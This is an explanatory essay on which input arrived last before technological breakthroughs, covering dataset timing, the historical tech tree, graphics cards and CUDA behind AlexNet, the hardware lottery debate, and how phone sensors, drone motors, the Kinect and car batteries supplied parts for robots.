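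Wissner-Gross compared only six breakthroughs, which John Snow Labs' *Datasets VS Algorithms* lists: speech recognition in 1994, Deep Blue's defeat of Garry Kasparov at chess, Google's translation from Arabic and Chinese, IBM Watson's quiz-show victory, Google's image classifier GoogLeNet, and a DeepMind program that learned to play Atari games. For speech recognition, Wissner-Gross dated the algorithm, the hidden Markov model, to 1984 and the dataset, spoken articles from the Wall Street Journal, to 1991. The breakthrough therefore came ten years after the algorithm and three years after the dataset.

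Six cases is a very small sample, but if the two inputs were equally likely to arrive last, the dataset would be the later one in all six only once in 64 tries. The omission of hardware is a more serious problem, because a comparison of two inputs picks out the later of the two even if a third arrived later still. Deep Blue examined around 200 million positions a second on chips designed for chess, and a collection of grandmaster games would not have beaten Kasparov without those chips.

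The short delay from the dataset may also reflect reverse causation, because people often assemble a dataset when they think a problem is nearly solvable or when they are already building the system that will use it. Google gathered text while building its translation system, so the delay was bound to be short. Algorithms seldom have as clear a starting date as datasets. Engineers were applying hidden Markov models to speech in the 1970s, and counting from then would add roughly a decade to the delay.

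The comparison also left out datasets that led to no breakthrough. Its six cases were chosen because an advance had come, so they are weak evidence that a promising new dataset will lead to one within three years.

### A map of what depends on what

Étienne Fortier-Dubois is building a much larger record, the historical tech tree, which he describes in the magazine Asterisk. It places over 1,550 technologies on a timeline, from stone tools to robotaxis, and joins them with more than 1,700 links. Each link runs from an earlier technology to a later one that improved on it, used it or otherwise followed from it. The tree is a directed acyclic graph, which means that following the links never leads back to the starting point.

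Researchers could use a complete graph of this kind to find an invention's gating input almost mechanically, by looking up everything the invention required and taking whichever item arrived last. They could also identify inventions that appeared long after all their recorded parts were available. For example, glass-blowing is about 2,000 years old, but the earliest evidence for an hourglass is an Italian painting of 1338, so a lack of blown glass cannot explain the 1,300-year delay.

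The present tree is far too sparse for that. It has about 1.1 links per technology, whereas most inventions depend on dozens of earlier ones, so the last necessary part will often be missing. The tree also doesn't distinguish requirements from inspirations. Weather forecasting needed the telegraph, because before it no message could travel faster than the weather. The movie camera descends from the Colt revolver, because the astronomer Pierre Janssen adapted the revolver's rotating mechanism in 1874 to take photographs in quick succession. Without the revolver, somebody would probably have found another way to move the plates.

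Fortier-Dubois also has to choose a date for each invention. He normally uses the date of the first practical version, which for the light-emitting diode could be 1927, 1962 or 1968. He leaves out most later improvements, most independent inventions and the spread of a technology from one place to another.

For studying hardware, the most important thing the tree omits is price. It gives each technology a single date, though the price may keep falling for decades. It doesn't show when a component becomes ten times cheaper, even if that is when another industry can first afford to use it. Fortier-Dubois does not think anyone can extrapolate from the tree to the next big technology.

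### The inventions that never came

A list of inventions leaves out those that nobody ever made, so Potter's figures can overstate the chance that an invention will appear soon after its parts are ready. Suppose that 1,000 inventions become straightforward in 1900. Inventors make 100 of them within ten years and another 50 later, and nobody ever makes the rest. A historian's list would contain only the 150, and two-thirds of those would have arrived within ten years. But someone who knew in 1900 that the parts for a particular invention were ready could have expected only a one-in-ten chance of it arriving within ten years.

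A list that ends at a fixed date also overrepresents short waits. Potter's 2025 list stops at 1970, so it can include an invention that became straightforward in 1960 only if somebody made it within ten years. This bias particularly affects the twentieth century, when waits look shortest.

Multiple invention offers a rough way to estimate how many inventions are missing. Suppose that independent inventors hit on each feasible invention at random, m of them on average. Some inventions get three inventors, some get one and some, by bad luck, get none. If the numbers follow the Poisson distribution, the usual model for random counts of this kind, then:

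share of feasible inventions that nobody makes = e^(−m)

share of actual inventions with two or more inventors = 1 − m / (e^m − 1)

Potter found more than one success or near-success for 38% of his inventions. That corresponds to an m of about 0.89, which would mean that 41% of feasible inventions were never made. His wider count of parallel efforts, 55%, gives an m of about 1.44 and a missing share of 24%. The model is crude and can err in both directions. Inventors often give up when they hear that someone else has succeeded, which hides parallel efforts and makes the missing share look too large. Some inventions attract far more people than others, which makes the missing share look too small. Potter's sample also omits the obscure inventions that nobody pursued, so the true share could be well above either figure.

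Potter's result for the twentieth century is therefore more useful for explaining an invention than for predicting one. It makes sense to explain a modern invention by looking first for an input that arrived in the ten years or so before it, but the result doesn't show how likely an invention is to follow once an input has arrived.

To estimate that probability, a study would have to start with components. It could take one, list the uses people proposed for it when it became available, and count how many worked and how soon. Old patents for machines that nobody could yet build, like Lilienfeld's, would be a good source of such proposals.

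## How graphics cards made for games enabled deep learning

The history of the programmable graphics card can be traced forwards, from its release to the uses people tried for it. Chipmakers made the cards flexible enough for general calculation around 2001, and researchers were trying them on neural networks within about three years. AlexNet, the result that persuaded most of the field, came in 2012. That was about eleven years after the cards became flexible enough, compared with 38 years between the vacuum tube and the electronic computer.

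### The same arithmetic

A game's world is made of triangles. When the player turns, the computer calculates where each triangle's corners now appear by multiplying their coordinates by a small table of numbers. Each new coordinate is a sum of products. The computer then calculates a colour for each of perhaps two million pixels, many times a second. Each corner can be calculated independently of the others, as can almost all the pixels, so a chip with hundreds of slow, simple processors finishes long before a chip with two fast ones.

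An artificial neuron also adds up products, each of which is an input multiplied by a weight, and then applies a simple function to the total. A layer of 1,000 neurons with 1,000 inputs each needs a million multiplications for one image. A batch of 100 images needs 100 million multiplications, which make up 100,000 separate sums. The chip can do those sums in any order or all at once.

Training as a whole is harder to split up. Each small adjustment of the weights starts from the result of the one before, so a researcher cannot just give parts of the job to different computers and combine the answers at the end. Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, argued that the parallel work had to come from inside each adjustment, which is work that suits a graphics card. Their card, an Nvidia GeForce GTX 280, had 240 cores and could handle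 thousands of tiny tasks at a time. An ordinary processor (a CPU) devotes far more of its transistors to storing recent data and controlling the order of operations, which helps it run a word processor but does little to speed up a huge multiplication.

### Who paid for the chip

Designing a new chip typically costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years, according to Hooker. If a design cost $60 million, that would come to $6 per card spread over ten million gamers, but $60,000 per laboratory spread over 1,000 AI laboratories, before manufacturing costs. Probably fewer than 1,000 laboratories wanted such a chip. Timothy B. Lee, who took an AI course at Princeton in 2008, recalls in Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* that neural networks looked like a backwater at the time.

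Companies had tried to sell parallel computers directly to researchers. The best known, Thinking Machines, built the Connection Machine in 1985 and went bankrupt after it lost its funding from DARPA, the American military research agency. Gamers, by contrast, replaced their graphics cards every few years and paid for a better chip each time.

Graphics cards made for games were hard to use for anything else. Before 2007, a scientist who wanted to run a calculation on one had to write it as a drawing task, with the numbers stored as colours. Nvidia's CUDA platform let programmers write ordinary code for the card instead. CUDA is sometimes dated to 2006 and sometimes to 2007 because Nvidia unveiled the design in 2006 and released the software in 2007, as BTW Media's *Jensen Huang's long CUDA bet turned the GPU into a computing platform* explains.

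Ian Buck, who led the work, told Computer Weekly's *CUDA at 20* in 2026 that the important decision was to keep the C programming language, which scientists already knew, and change it as little as possible. A programmer marked part of a program, and the card ran that part on all its cores. In *Scalable Parallel Programming*, Nickolls, Buck and colleagues (2008) wanted programs to spread automatically across however many cores a chip had, so that code written for one card would run faster on the next. Nvidia also put CUDA in every card it sold, including the cheap ones, so a student with a gaming computer already owned the equipment needed to use it.

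By Buck's estimate, this cost billions and brought no profit for ten years. OnMSFT reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said CUDA raised costs by 50% at a company with a gross margin of 35%. If a chip sells for $100 and costs $65 to make, a 50% rise brings the cost to $97.50 and leaves $2.50. Nvidia's yearly margins never fell close to 2.5%, so the 50% must describe something narrower than the company's total costs. Investors still disliked the plan. Nvidia's shares had lost 70% of their value by the end of 2008, though most shares fell sharply that year. Downloads of CUDA peaked in 2009 and then declined for three years, so anyone judging the platform by its downloads just before AlexNet would have concluded that it had no future.

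### From handwritten digits to ImageNet

The first experiments came before CUDA, but they persuaded few researchers to use graphics cards. Kyoung-Su Oh and Keechul Jung ran a neural network on a graphics card in 2004, and in 2006 Kumar Chellapilla and colleagues at Microsoft used a graphics card to train networks that read documents.

Raina and colleagues measured how much faster a graphics card was than a CPU at training neural networks. For a single-layer network with 45 million weights, processing a million examples took 29 minutes on the card and almost 35 hours on a two-core CPU with highly tuned code, which made the card about 73 times faster. It was 13 times faster for the smallest network they tried, and about 10 times faster for a type designed for larger images, in which each neuron takes input from only a patch of the image. The card cut the training time of a network with 100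 million weights from several weeks to about a day. The published networks of the same kind that they listed had between 1.6 and 3.8 million weights.

In the same year, Geoffrey Hinton's research group at the University of Toronto used CUDA to train a network to recognise speech. Hinton told a conference of about a thousand researchers to buy Nvidia cards, then wrote to Nvidia to ask for a free one, but the company refused.

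The clearest demonstration came in 2010, when Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Switzerland used a graphics card to train a plain neural network with many layers on distorted copies of handwritten digits. Researchers had known about this kind of network since the 1980s. It misread 0.35% of the digits in a standard test, the best result up to then. Nearly everything except the card was old, so the result is good evidence that slow machines had been holding the method back. But the previous record was about 0.4%, and the new network didn't make any new applications possible.

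Photographs were much harder. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, described a network later named AlexNet after the paper's first author. A convolutional network slides the same small filters across the whole picture, so it needs far fewer weights than a network that treats each part separately. AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million weights. Yann LeCun, who developed this type of network to read cheques, had described one with 60,000 weights in 1998.

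Krizhevsky's network was too large to fit on one GTX 580, a gaming card that cost about $500 when it came out in late 2010. The version the team used had 3 gigabytes of memory, so he put half the neurons on each of two cards and let the cards exchange data only at certain layers. Training took five to six days, with about 90 passes through 1.2 million labelled photographs.

In the 2012 ImageNet contest the team's entry had a top-5 error of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. (Top-5 error is the share of pictures for which the right label is not among the program's five best guesses.) The 15.3% came from averaging seven networks, two of which had first trained on the entire ImageNet collection of 15 million images. The single network that trained on the two cards for six days, which people often credit with the 15.3%, scored 18.2%, still 8 points ahead of the runner-up. Averaging five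 networks trained only on the contest's images gave 16.4%.

### What arrived last

AlexNet needed several things, and it is possible to put rough dates on them.

| Input | Available from |
|---|---|
| Backpropagation, the standard way to train networks with several layers, in widespread use | 1986 |
| Convolutional networks trained by backpropagation | 1989 |
| Programmable graphics cards | about 2001 |
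| CUDA software | 2007 |
| ImageNet | 2009 |
| Rectified linear units, a simpler neuron that trains faster | 2010 |
| GTX 580 | late 2010 |
| Dropout, a method that stops a network from memorising its examples | July 2012 |
| AlexNet | autumn 2012 |

It is doubtful that dropout, a few lines of code, was necessary, although these dates alone would make it the gating input. Krizhevsky and colleagues report that without it their network overfitted badly, learning the training pictures too closely and doing worse on new ones. But a smaller network would have overfitted less and might still have won, since the actual network led by 8 points. ResNet, which won the contest in 2015, did not use dropout. Hinton's group also developed dropout while working on networks like this one, so dropout was partly a product of having fast machines to experiment on.

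The case for the faster neuron is stronger. In a test, a small network using it reached a given training error six times faster than one using the traditional kind. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that they could not have experimented with such large networks without it. At that rate, a six-day run would have taken over a month with the traditional neuron.

Deep learning also needed larger datasets. Earlier collections had tens of thousands of labelled images, too few to train a network the size of AlexNet without severe overfitting. Fei-Fei Li began ImageNet, a much larger collection, at Princeton in 2007. She and her student Jia Deng calculated that undergraduates would need more than 18 years to choose and label the pictures. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments, cut that to two years. ImageNet, too, therefore depended on a borrowed component,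 in this case a labour market.

ImageNet alone was not enough to produce a large drop in error. Eleven teams entered the first contest, in 2010, and the winner's error rate was 28.2%. The 2011 winner barely improved on that. On the 2010 test pictures, the best published error rate before AlexNet was 25.7%, and AlexNet reduced it to 17.0%. The pictures were the same, so the gain of nearly 9 percentage points came from the network, the training methods and the graphics cards that made both practical.

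Krizhevsky and colleagues also varied some inputs one at a time. A network with half as many filters in most layers, trained on one card, had a top-5 error 1.2 points higher than the network trained on two. Using a network with an extra layer, pretrained on 15 million images, reduced the error from 18.2% to 16.6%. These effects are small compared with the team's lead over everyone else, which suggests that no single input was badly short by 2012. We can infer little from them about what would have happened if an input had been missing altogether.

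Without graphics cards, the six-day run would have taken between about four months and two years on a single two-core CPU. This estimate assumes that each card did the work of 10 to 70 such CPUs, the range Raina and colleagues found for their larger networks. The GTX 580 was faster than their card, so the run would probably have taken even longer. Developing a new method would have been impractical if each attempt took two years.

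But a slightly older card might have been enough. The GTX 280 of 2008 had a little under 60% of the GTX 580's theoretical speed, so on speed alone the run might have taken nine or ten days. Cards with 4 gigabytes of memory were already on sale in 2009, though they cost more than gaming cards. (The same is not true of modern models, since a GPT-4-sized run on 2012 cards would have cost far more than any AI laboratory then spent.) From about 2009, the dataset existed and the hardware was nearly good enough, yet nobody entered a deep neural network in the contest until Hinton's team did in 2012. Part of the three-year delay was spent developing better methods, and part occurred because most people in the field did not expect deep networks to work.

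The three-year gap also fits Alexander Wissner-Gross's finding that breakthroughs tend to come about three years after their datasets. But the dataset and an adequate graphics card became available so close together that we cannot tell from the timing which mattered more. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote at the time that memory and training time were the main limits on the size of their network, and that faster GPUs and bigger datasets would be enough to improve the results.

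### Twelve cards against a thousand machines

Google had meanwhile trained a very large network without graphics cards. Quoc Le and colleagues wrote in *Building high level features* (2012) that researchers usually shrank their data and networks to finish training in a practical time, which limited what the networks could learn. Le's team instead trained a network with more than a billion weights on 10 million unlabeled frames from YouTube videos, using 16,000 CPU cores across 1,000 machines. After a few days, the network contained neurons that responded to faces and to cats.

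Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013), in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, repeated the experiment at Stanford on graphics cards. This is the nearest thing to a direct comparison of inputs in the early history of deep learning, because they followed Google's network design and training method closely and also took 10 million pictures from YouTube. Three machines with four cards each trained a network of 1.8 billion weights in a couple of days. Its best neuron could tell faces from other pictures 88.2% of the time, where guessing would score 64.7%. (Hooker writes of two CPU cores and four GPUs, which understates it. There were twelve GPUs and 24 CPU cores.)

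Twelve cards did the work of 16,000 cores, so each card replaced more than 1,300 cores. Raina and colleagues, on a fairly similar calculation, had found that a card matched at most about 145. The newer cards were faster, but hardly nine times faster, so much of the difference probably came from the way Google's machines worked together. Coates and colleagues explain that a card could work out an adjustment to 250 million weights in milliseconds per image, but sending those weights, a gigabyte of data, to another machine over an ordinary network cable took at least eight seconds. They therefore bought InfiniBand, a fast connection from the supercomputer market, which can move a gigabyte in about a seventh of a second. The saving came from changing the processors, the cables and the software together.

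The paper gives no prices, and those in the press are not all reliable. The Register's *Google Brain king slashes cost of AI gear* repeats Wired's estimate of $1 million for Google's equipment and $20,000 for Stanford's, but applies the $20,000 to a larger cluster of 16 machines. That cannot be right, because the cards cost over $400 each, according to SlashGear's *NVIDIA GPU neural network makes Google's cat-spotter look dumb*, so the cluster's 64 cards alone cost more than $25,000. The $20,000 is believable for the three-machine system, which had about $5,000 worth of cards. The $1 million looks low, since it allows only $1,000 for each 16-core server. Another estimate from the time is $5 million for Google's equipment and $33,000 for Stanford's. Google's equipment therefore seems to have cost about 50 to 150 times as much as Stanford's. If price-performance improved at a typical rate of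 1.33 times a year, a laboratory with a flat budget would have had to wait almost 14 years for a fiftyfold fall in price.

In 2012, an organization with enough money could use other hardware instead of graphics cards, so the cards were necessary for universities but not for Google. It does not follow that large companies could have started deep learning without them. Someone would have had to approve a million dollars of equipment for a method that most experts thought obsolete, which was unlikely, while two $500 cards needed no one's approval.

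Within a year of becoming cheap, computing had stopped being the limit on recognizing faces and cats in pictures. Coates and colleagues went on to train a network of 11.2 billion weights on all 16 machines, in about three days. It was 6.5 times as large as the biggest network Google had reported, but it did worse than their own smaller network, scoring 86.5% instead of 88.2% on faces and 69.4% instead of 73.0% on cats. Both networks used the same pictures and much the same design, and the team suspected that networks of this size needed new algorithms.

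### Luck or investment

Pat Gelsinger, then the head of Intel, said in an interview at MIT that Huang "got extraordinarily lucky". Gelsinger regretted that Intel had given up Larrabee, its own attempt at a programmable graphics chip. According to 3DTested's *Intel CEO says Nvidia’s AI dominance is pure luck*, Bryan Catanzaro, a vice-president at Nvidia who had worked on the Stanford experiment, replied that Intel had lacked vision and execution.

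Both men had a stake in the answer, but their claims are compatible. Nvidia deliberately spent heavily for years to make its chips programmable, against the wishes of many investors. It bet that cheap parallel computing would have some important use, without knowing which. It had in mind customers who simulated the weather or looked for oil. Nvidia had very little invested in AI when Krizhevsky trained AlexNet, according to Tom's Hardware's *Two GTX 580s in SLI are responsible for the AI we have*, and it had turned down Hinton's request for a card.

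It is harder to say how much Nvidia's investment in CUDA sped up the arrival of deep learning. The experiments of 2004 and 2006 show that a determined programmer could run neural networks on graphics cards without CUDA, and other firms were also making their graphics chips more programmable. Without Nvidia's spending, deep learning would probably have come somewhat later and on another company's cards. The decisive investment was one executive's choice, so forecasters could not have predicted it from trends in chip prices.

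### The hardware lottery

Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. In her account, neural networks lost out for decades because the available machines were CPUs and the favoured languages, LISP and Prolog, were made for manipulating logical statements. This changed when graphics cards became programmable.

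Hooker makes two claims. The first, that unsuitable hardware delayed deep learning, has good evidence behind it. The second is that hardware determines which ideas succeed regardless of their merit, so better ideas may be unused for lack of the right chip. Hooker's example is the capsule network, a 2017 design meant to cope better with rotated objects. It runs reasonably well on CPUs but very badly on chips built for multiplying large matrices. This shows that the design was at a disadvantage, but not that it would have succeeded otherwise, and Hooker acknowledges how hard it is to work out what would have succeeded on different hardware.

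The usual reply to Hooker comes from Rich Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning, whose essay *The Bitter Lesson* argues that the methods that make the best use of growing computing power win in the end. On this view, deep learning won because it kept improving as people gave it more computing power. Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg of Google DeepMind set out both sides in the blog Computer Architecture Today and lean towards Hooker's. They argue that if everyone buys chips for one kind of arithmetic, nobody will notice what is missing until the favoured method stalls. Sutton's reply is also somewhat circular, because in practice "scales well" has meant scaling well on the chips people have.

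One way to separate merit from fit is to count arithmetic as well as time. Suppose that method A needs 100 units of arithmetic to reach some result and a GPU runs it at 80% of full speed, while method B needs only 40 units but runs at 10%:

time for A = 100 / 0.8 = 125

time for B = 40 / 0.1 = 400

Researchers with GPUs would choose A, which is more than three times as fast. On a chip that ran both at 40% of full speed, A would take 250 and B would take 100. A method that loses on time but wins on arithmetic is a real victim of the lottery, whereas one that loses on both cannot blame the chip. (The test is unfair to a neglected method in one respect, since years of tuning will have reduced the arithmetic that A needs.)

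Some historical cases provide rougher tests. Neural networks succeeded on hardware that did not suit them when the task was small enough or the budget large enough. LeCun's networks at one point read more than a tenth of the cheques deposited in the United States, long before anyone trained networks on graphics cards, and Google's network learned to recognise cats using CPUs. Rival methods could also use graphics cards. Catanzaro and colleagues adapted support vector machines, the type of classifier that won the first two ImageNet contests, to the cards in 2008, but support vector machines still lost the 2012 contest.

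A good fit with the hardware did not guarantee a method's success either. Raina and colleagues used a graphics card to speed up deep belief networks, which learn from unlabelled examples one layer at a time, by as much as 73 times. Their other method, sparse coding, sped up by only 5 to 15 times on the same card, which is the sort of bias Hooker describes. But within a few years most image researchers had dropped deep belief networks too, in favour of training on labelled pictures as AlexNet did. The card seems to have determined which methods were practical to try at scale, and researchers then chose among those based on results.

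Researchers also change their ideas to fit the chip, which makes the bias harder to see. The first code that Coates and colleagues wrote ran at less than a third of their cards' peak speed. They got it to between 700 and 900 billion operations a second partly by changing the network, and nobody recorded the change as a failure of the earlier design. In the new version, neurons in a block all took input from the same patch of the image, so the card could do the work as ordinary matrix multiplication.

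AI is now the chip industry's leading market, and designers build chips specifically for neural networks. In late 2025, Nvidia licensed a new type of chip from Groq that works alongside the GPU and also multiplies tables of numbers. Software is becoming more specialised too. Buck told Computer Weekly that 400 Nvidia engineers had spent four months on one language model, DeepSeek-R1, and made it run four times as fast on the same hardware. He added that 95% of what they learned applies to every other model in use. This helps those models and leaves methods that work differently further behind.

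Buck also described AI agents that write and tune CUDA code, which used to require scarce experts. If they can do this as easily for an unusual method as for a common one, more ideas will be tested fairly on existing chips. Someone will still have to pay for a new chip if a method needs a different kind.

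## How phones, drones and electric cars supplied parts for robots

A robot needs many more kinds of hardware than a program in a data centre. It has to sense its orientation, measure distances, move and carry its own power. Robots have never sold in large enough numbers to make these parts cheap, so roboticists have relied on parts made cheap by sales of other products. Bicycle factories similarly relied on tools developed for gunmaking, and AI researchers on graphics cards made for gamers.

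### Phone sensors and drones

A drone with four propellers stays level because a small computer, the autopilot, measures its tilt and adjusts the motors hundreds of times a second. Without these corrections, nothing would level the drone after it tipped, and the propellers would push it sideways.

The autopilot uses two kinds of sensor. A gyroscope measures how fast the drone is turning, and the autopilot adds up the turning to get an angle. Small errors add up as well: a gyroscope that reads 0.1 degrees per second when nothing is moving puts the estimate 6 degrees out after a minute. An accelerometer measures acceleration, including the effect of gravity, so in steady flight it shows which way is down. Its errors do not build up, but every jolt disturbs it. The autopilot therefore relies on the gyroscope from moment to moment and uses the accelerometer to correct it slowly. A simple version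 repeats this calculation 100 times a second:

new angle = 0.98 × (old angle + turning rate × 0.01) + 0.02 × angle from the accelerometer

With this correction the faulty gyroscope leaves the estimate only about 0.05 degrees out, however long the flight lasts.

Carmakers were early bulk buyers of tiny silicon accelerometers, which they used to trigger airbags. Phone makers then bought far more of them, and from about 2010 they bought gyroscopes too. By 2012 single-chip motion sensors had replaced separate ones. Around 2010 some hobbyists were building autopilots with gyroscopes taken from Nintendo Wii game controllers, which suggests that cheap gyroscopes were still hard to get.

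Drones also needed light batteries, small processors and efficient motors. All of these improved in the same years, largely thanks to phones, laptops and model aircraft, so we can't tell from dates alone how much each one contributed. An older machine provides a little evidence. The US Army's de Bothezat helicopter lifted people on four rotors in 1922, but it was so hard to control that the Army gave it up. This suggests that automatic balance was still missing ninety years before the drone boom, when enough lift was already available, at least in a large machine.

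### Drone motors in robot legs

Drones created a large market for motors that are light but produce a strong twisting force, or torque, because a drone motor turns a big propeller without a gearbox. Robot legs need the same kind of motor. Ben Katz, then an undergraduate at MIT, wrote in *Low cost, high performance actuators for dynamic robots* (2016) that model aircraft and drones had made such motors extremely cheap, but that roboticists had mostly neglected them.

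For his master's thesis, *A Low Cost Modular Actuator for Dynamic Robots* (2018), Katz built a complete robot joint around a motor that cost $60 to $90. A nearly identical drone motor, the T-Motor U8, cost over three times as much, and its only advantage was that it could sustain slightly more torque. Including the gearbox and electronics, the parts for each joint cost about $300. His laboratory's larger robot, the MIT Cheetah 3, had custom-made motors, and one of its joints cost more than all the hardware in Katz's robot.

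The gearbox mattered as much as the motor. A gearbox lets a motor spin fast while the joint turns slowly with more torque, and robot makers often use ratios of around 100 to 1. That works badly in a leg that runs. When the foot hits the ground the joint stops suddenly, but the motor's rotor is still spinning, and the gears and leg have to absorb its energy:

energy = ½ × rotor inertia × (gear ratio × joint speed)²

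Katz used a gear ratio of 6. With a ratio of 60, the same motor at the same joint speed would deliver a hundred times as much energy.

A spring in the leg would soften the blow, but the motor would then take longer to change the force at the foot. Katz worked out how the two are related:

peak torque on the gear = joint speed × gear ratio × rotor inertia × natural frequency

The natural frequency limits how quickly the joint can change its force. It is high for a stiff leg and low for a springy one. The weakest gear in Katz's joint could take 11 newton-metres, which allows a natural frequency of up to 101 cycles a second in a collision at full speed. If the gear ratio were 60 and nothing else changed, the limit would be 10 cycles a second, so one cycle would last a tenth of a second. When the earlier Cheetah 2 ran at 6 metres a second, each foot touched the ground for only 0.08 seconds. With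 a limit of 10 cycles a second, its motors could hardly have adjusted their push before the foot left the ground.

The low gear ratio also removed the need for a force sensor. Because the foot can easily push the motor backwards, the controller can estimate the force on the leg from the motor's current.

Katz's cheap gears had about 0.28 degrees of play, which would be a serious fault in some factory arms. He judged it harmless here because a running robot rarely needs to place its feet to within a centimetre. The battery was a 24-volt pack from Kobalt, a brand of cordless tools. The robot had four legs and twelve of these joints, and it did a backflip from standing on flat ground, which Katz believed no four-legged robot had done before. Researchers could risk breaking this small robot, but a backflip would have been daunting to try with the Cheetah 3, which weighed 41 kilograms and could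 injure its operators or wreck itself.

The expensive Cheetahs could already run using strong motors and low gear ratios, but the drone market let more people build such robots. The Chinese company Unitree was one of those builders. It made only four-legged robots three years ago and led the market for humanoids by 2025, according to *China's Unitree Will Dominate Global Robotics* (Knuhtsen, Ciminelli and Rintamaki, 2026). The joint motor in its Go1, a four-legged robot from 2021, has a gear ratio of about 6.3, very close to Katz's.

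The similarity between Unitree's robots and Katz's is weak evidence that Unitree copied him. Katz shared his code and design files, so other firms could have used them, but Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, had built a small four-legged robot with cheap brushless motors by 2016, two years before Katz's robot did a backflip. Because two people on different continents reached similar designs at about the same time, the similarity is better evidence that an input they both used had become available.

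### A depth camera from a game console

In November 2010 Microsoft released the Kinect, a $150 accessory for its Xbox console that let people control games by moving their bodies. It contained a depth camera, which measures the distance to each point in the picture. Earlier that year the robotics blog Hizook (2010) had listed one depth camera at about $9,000 and another at around $12,000. The Kinect recorded 640 × 480 points, about twelve times as many as the $9,000 camera's 176 × 144, for about a sixtieth of the price.

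Microsoft's *Kinect for Robotics* explains how the sensor works. A laser scatters a pattern of infrared dots over the room, and a camera a few centimetres to one side records where they land. The nearer the surface, the further a dot shifts in the picture. For the Kinect's lens and spacing, roughly:

shift in pixels = 43 / distance in metres

If a surface moves from one metre away to two, the dots on it shift by more than 20 pixels. If it moves from five metres to six, they shift by less than 2, so the measurement becomes poor at long range. Sunlight also drowns out the dots. *Invariant EKF Design for Scan Matching-aided Localization* (2015) compares the Kinect with two laser scanners that roboticists used:

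| Sensor | Price | Range | Width of view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinect (indoors only) | €100 | 5 m | 57° |
| Hokuyo UTM-30LX | €4,500 | 30 m | 270° |
| Velodyne HDL-32E | €22,000 | 70 m | 360° |

Researchers took up the Kinect quickly. In a talk listed in the programme of *OAGM/AAPR 2013* (2013), an Austrian computer vision workshop, Michael Zillich of TU Vienna said that cheap depth cameras had suddenly made many hard problems in robot vision more tractable. The cameras also made data much easier to collect. *RGBD Datasets* (Firman, 2016) recounts that before the Kinect, researchers who wanted images with depth built their own equipment or used 3D scanners costing tens of thousands of dollars. Scores of public datasets followed the Kinect's release. Alexander Wissner-Gross's comparison of datasets with algorithms would make the dataset the last input to arrive in a case like this, but researchers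 needed a cheap sensor before they could readily collect the data.

The Kinect gave many more laboratories a depth camera, but it gave robots little that the best-funded laboratories didn't already have. Cars with laser scanners had driven themselves across a desert in 2005, and Dieter Fox's group in Seattle had mapped the insides of buildings with a depth camera before the Kinect went on sale. A Wired article, quoted by Torrone in *Kinect Hackers Are Changing the Future of Robotics*, therefore overstated the Kinect's importance when it described autonomous robots as trapped in the lab until a cheaper way of mapping came along. The Kinect was also not always good enough to replace a laser. *Performance analysis of the Microsoft Kinect sensor* tested it in a bare room and an office corridor and found that it could map in real time, but that its short range and narrow view often made the maps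 inaccurate.

People who followed consumer electronics had some warning of the Kinect, though nobody could have predicted it from the prices of earlier depth cameras, which firms made almost by hand in small numbers. Microsoft announced the product in June 2009. In March 2010, Hizook reported that Fox expected a depth camera for under $100 that year, and a reader added that PrimeSense, which supplied the Kinect's sensor, expected its chips to cost $20 to $30 in volume.

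### What humanoid robots can borrow

Electric cars' largest contribution to robot parts has been cheaper batteries. Lithium-ion battery packs for all uses averaged about $115 per kilowatt-hour in 2024, down from over $1,000 in 2010. The Optimus humanoid prototype that Tesla showed in 2022 had a 2.3-kilowatt-hour pack, which would cost about $265 at the 2024 average price and over $2,300 at the 2010 price. (Packs for battery-electric cars averaged about $97 per kilowatt-hour in 2024, but small packs cost somewhat more.) Humanoids also use the kinds of magnets, power transistors and cameras that carmakers buy in bulk.

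Robots cannot use car motors in their joints, because a car motor typically delivers 100 kilowatts or more, while Katz's joint peaked at 250 watts. Robots share materials and manufacturing methods with cars, but someone still has to design and make the joints.

Other robot parts have no comparable market. Some humanoids move their legs with planetary roller screws, in which threaded rollers around a shaft turn a motor's rotation into a strong straight push. Manufacturers have to grind the threads very accurately, and other buyers, such as makers of aircraft and machine tools, need relatively few. Strain-wave gears, which provide a high gear ratio in a small space with almost no play, sell mainly to makers of factory robots, a small market compared with cars or phones. Dexterous hands and their touch sensors have hardly any buyers outside robotics and artificial limbs.

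Fraunhofer IPA, a German institute for manufacturing research, analysed the costs of humanoid hardware and judged hands to be the biggest bottleneck. It also found that joints, gears, batteries and sensors only partly meet industry's needs for robustness, service life and cost. So although electric cars have made batteries cheap, the batteries may not last long enough for a robot that works every shift.

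Robot hands are difficult to build partly because so much has to fit into them. The Apollo 2, a humanoid from the American company Apptronik, can use a five-fingered hand with 22 degrees of freedom, or independent movements, according to Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026). A pair of these hands has 44, compared with 29 joints in the entire Unitree G1 humanoid.

Politics can also make a part or a complete robot unavailable. Many robot bodies come from China, and in July 2026 the United States moved to ban future sales of Chinese-made robots on security grounds, as The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reports.

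### Parts or software

One way to test whether a robot's body is good enough is to have a person control it. Companies do this routinely to collect training data. In an interview in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, a roboticist who designed a set of difficult household tasks explains that a person guides the robot through the same task hundreds of times by remote control, and a model learns from the recordings. For every task robots learn this way, the hardware was good enough before the software was. This is a hardware overhang, but only for tasks an operator can do with that body.

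The same roboticist had expected two of the tasks, putting a key in a lock and spreading peanut butter, to need force sensors. The company Physical Intelligence did both with cameras alone, using data from more demonstrations in place of those sensors.

Testing a robot in simulation rules out worn gears, flat batteries and the price of parts as causes of failure. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which nine language models controlled a simulated Unitree G1. Each model had five practice attempts at each of ten tasks and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then tried each task in ten new scenes. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

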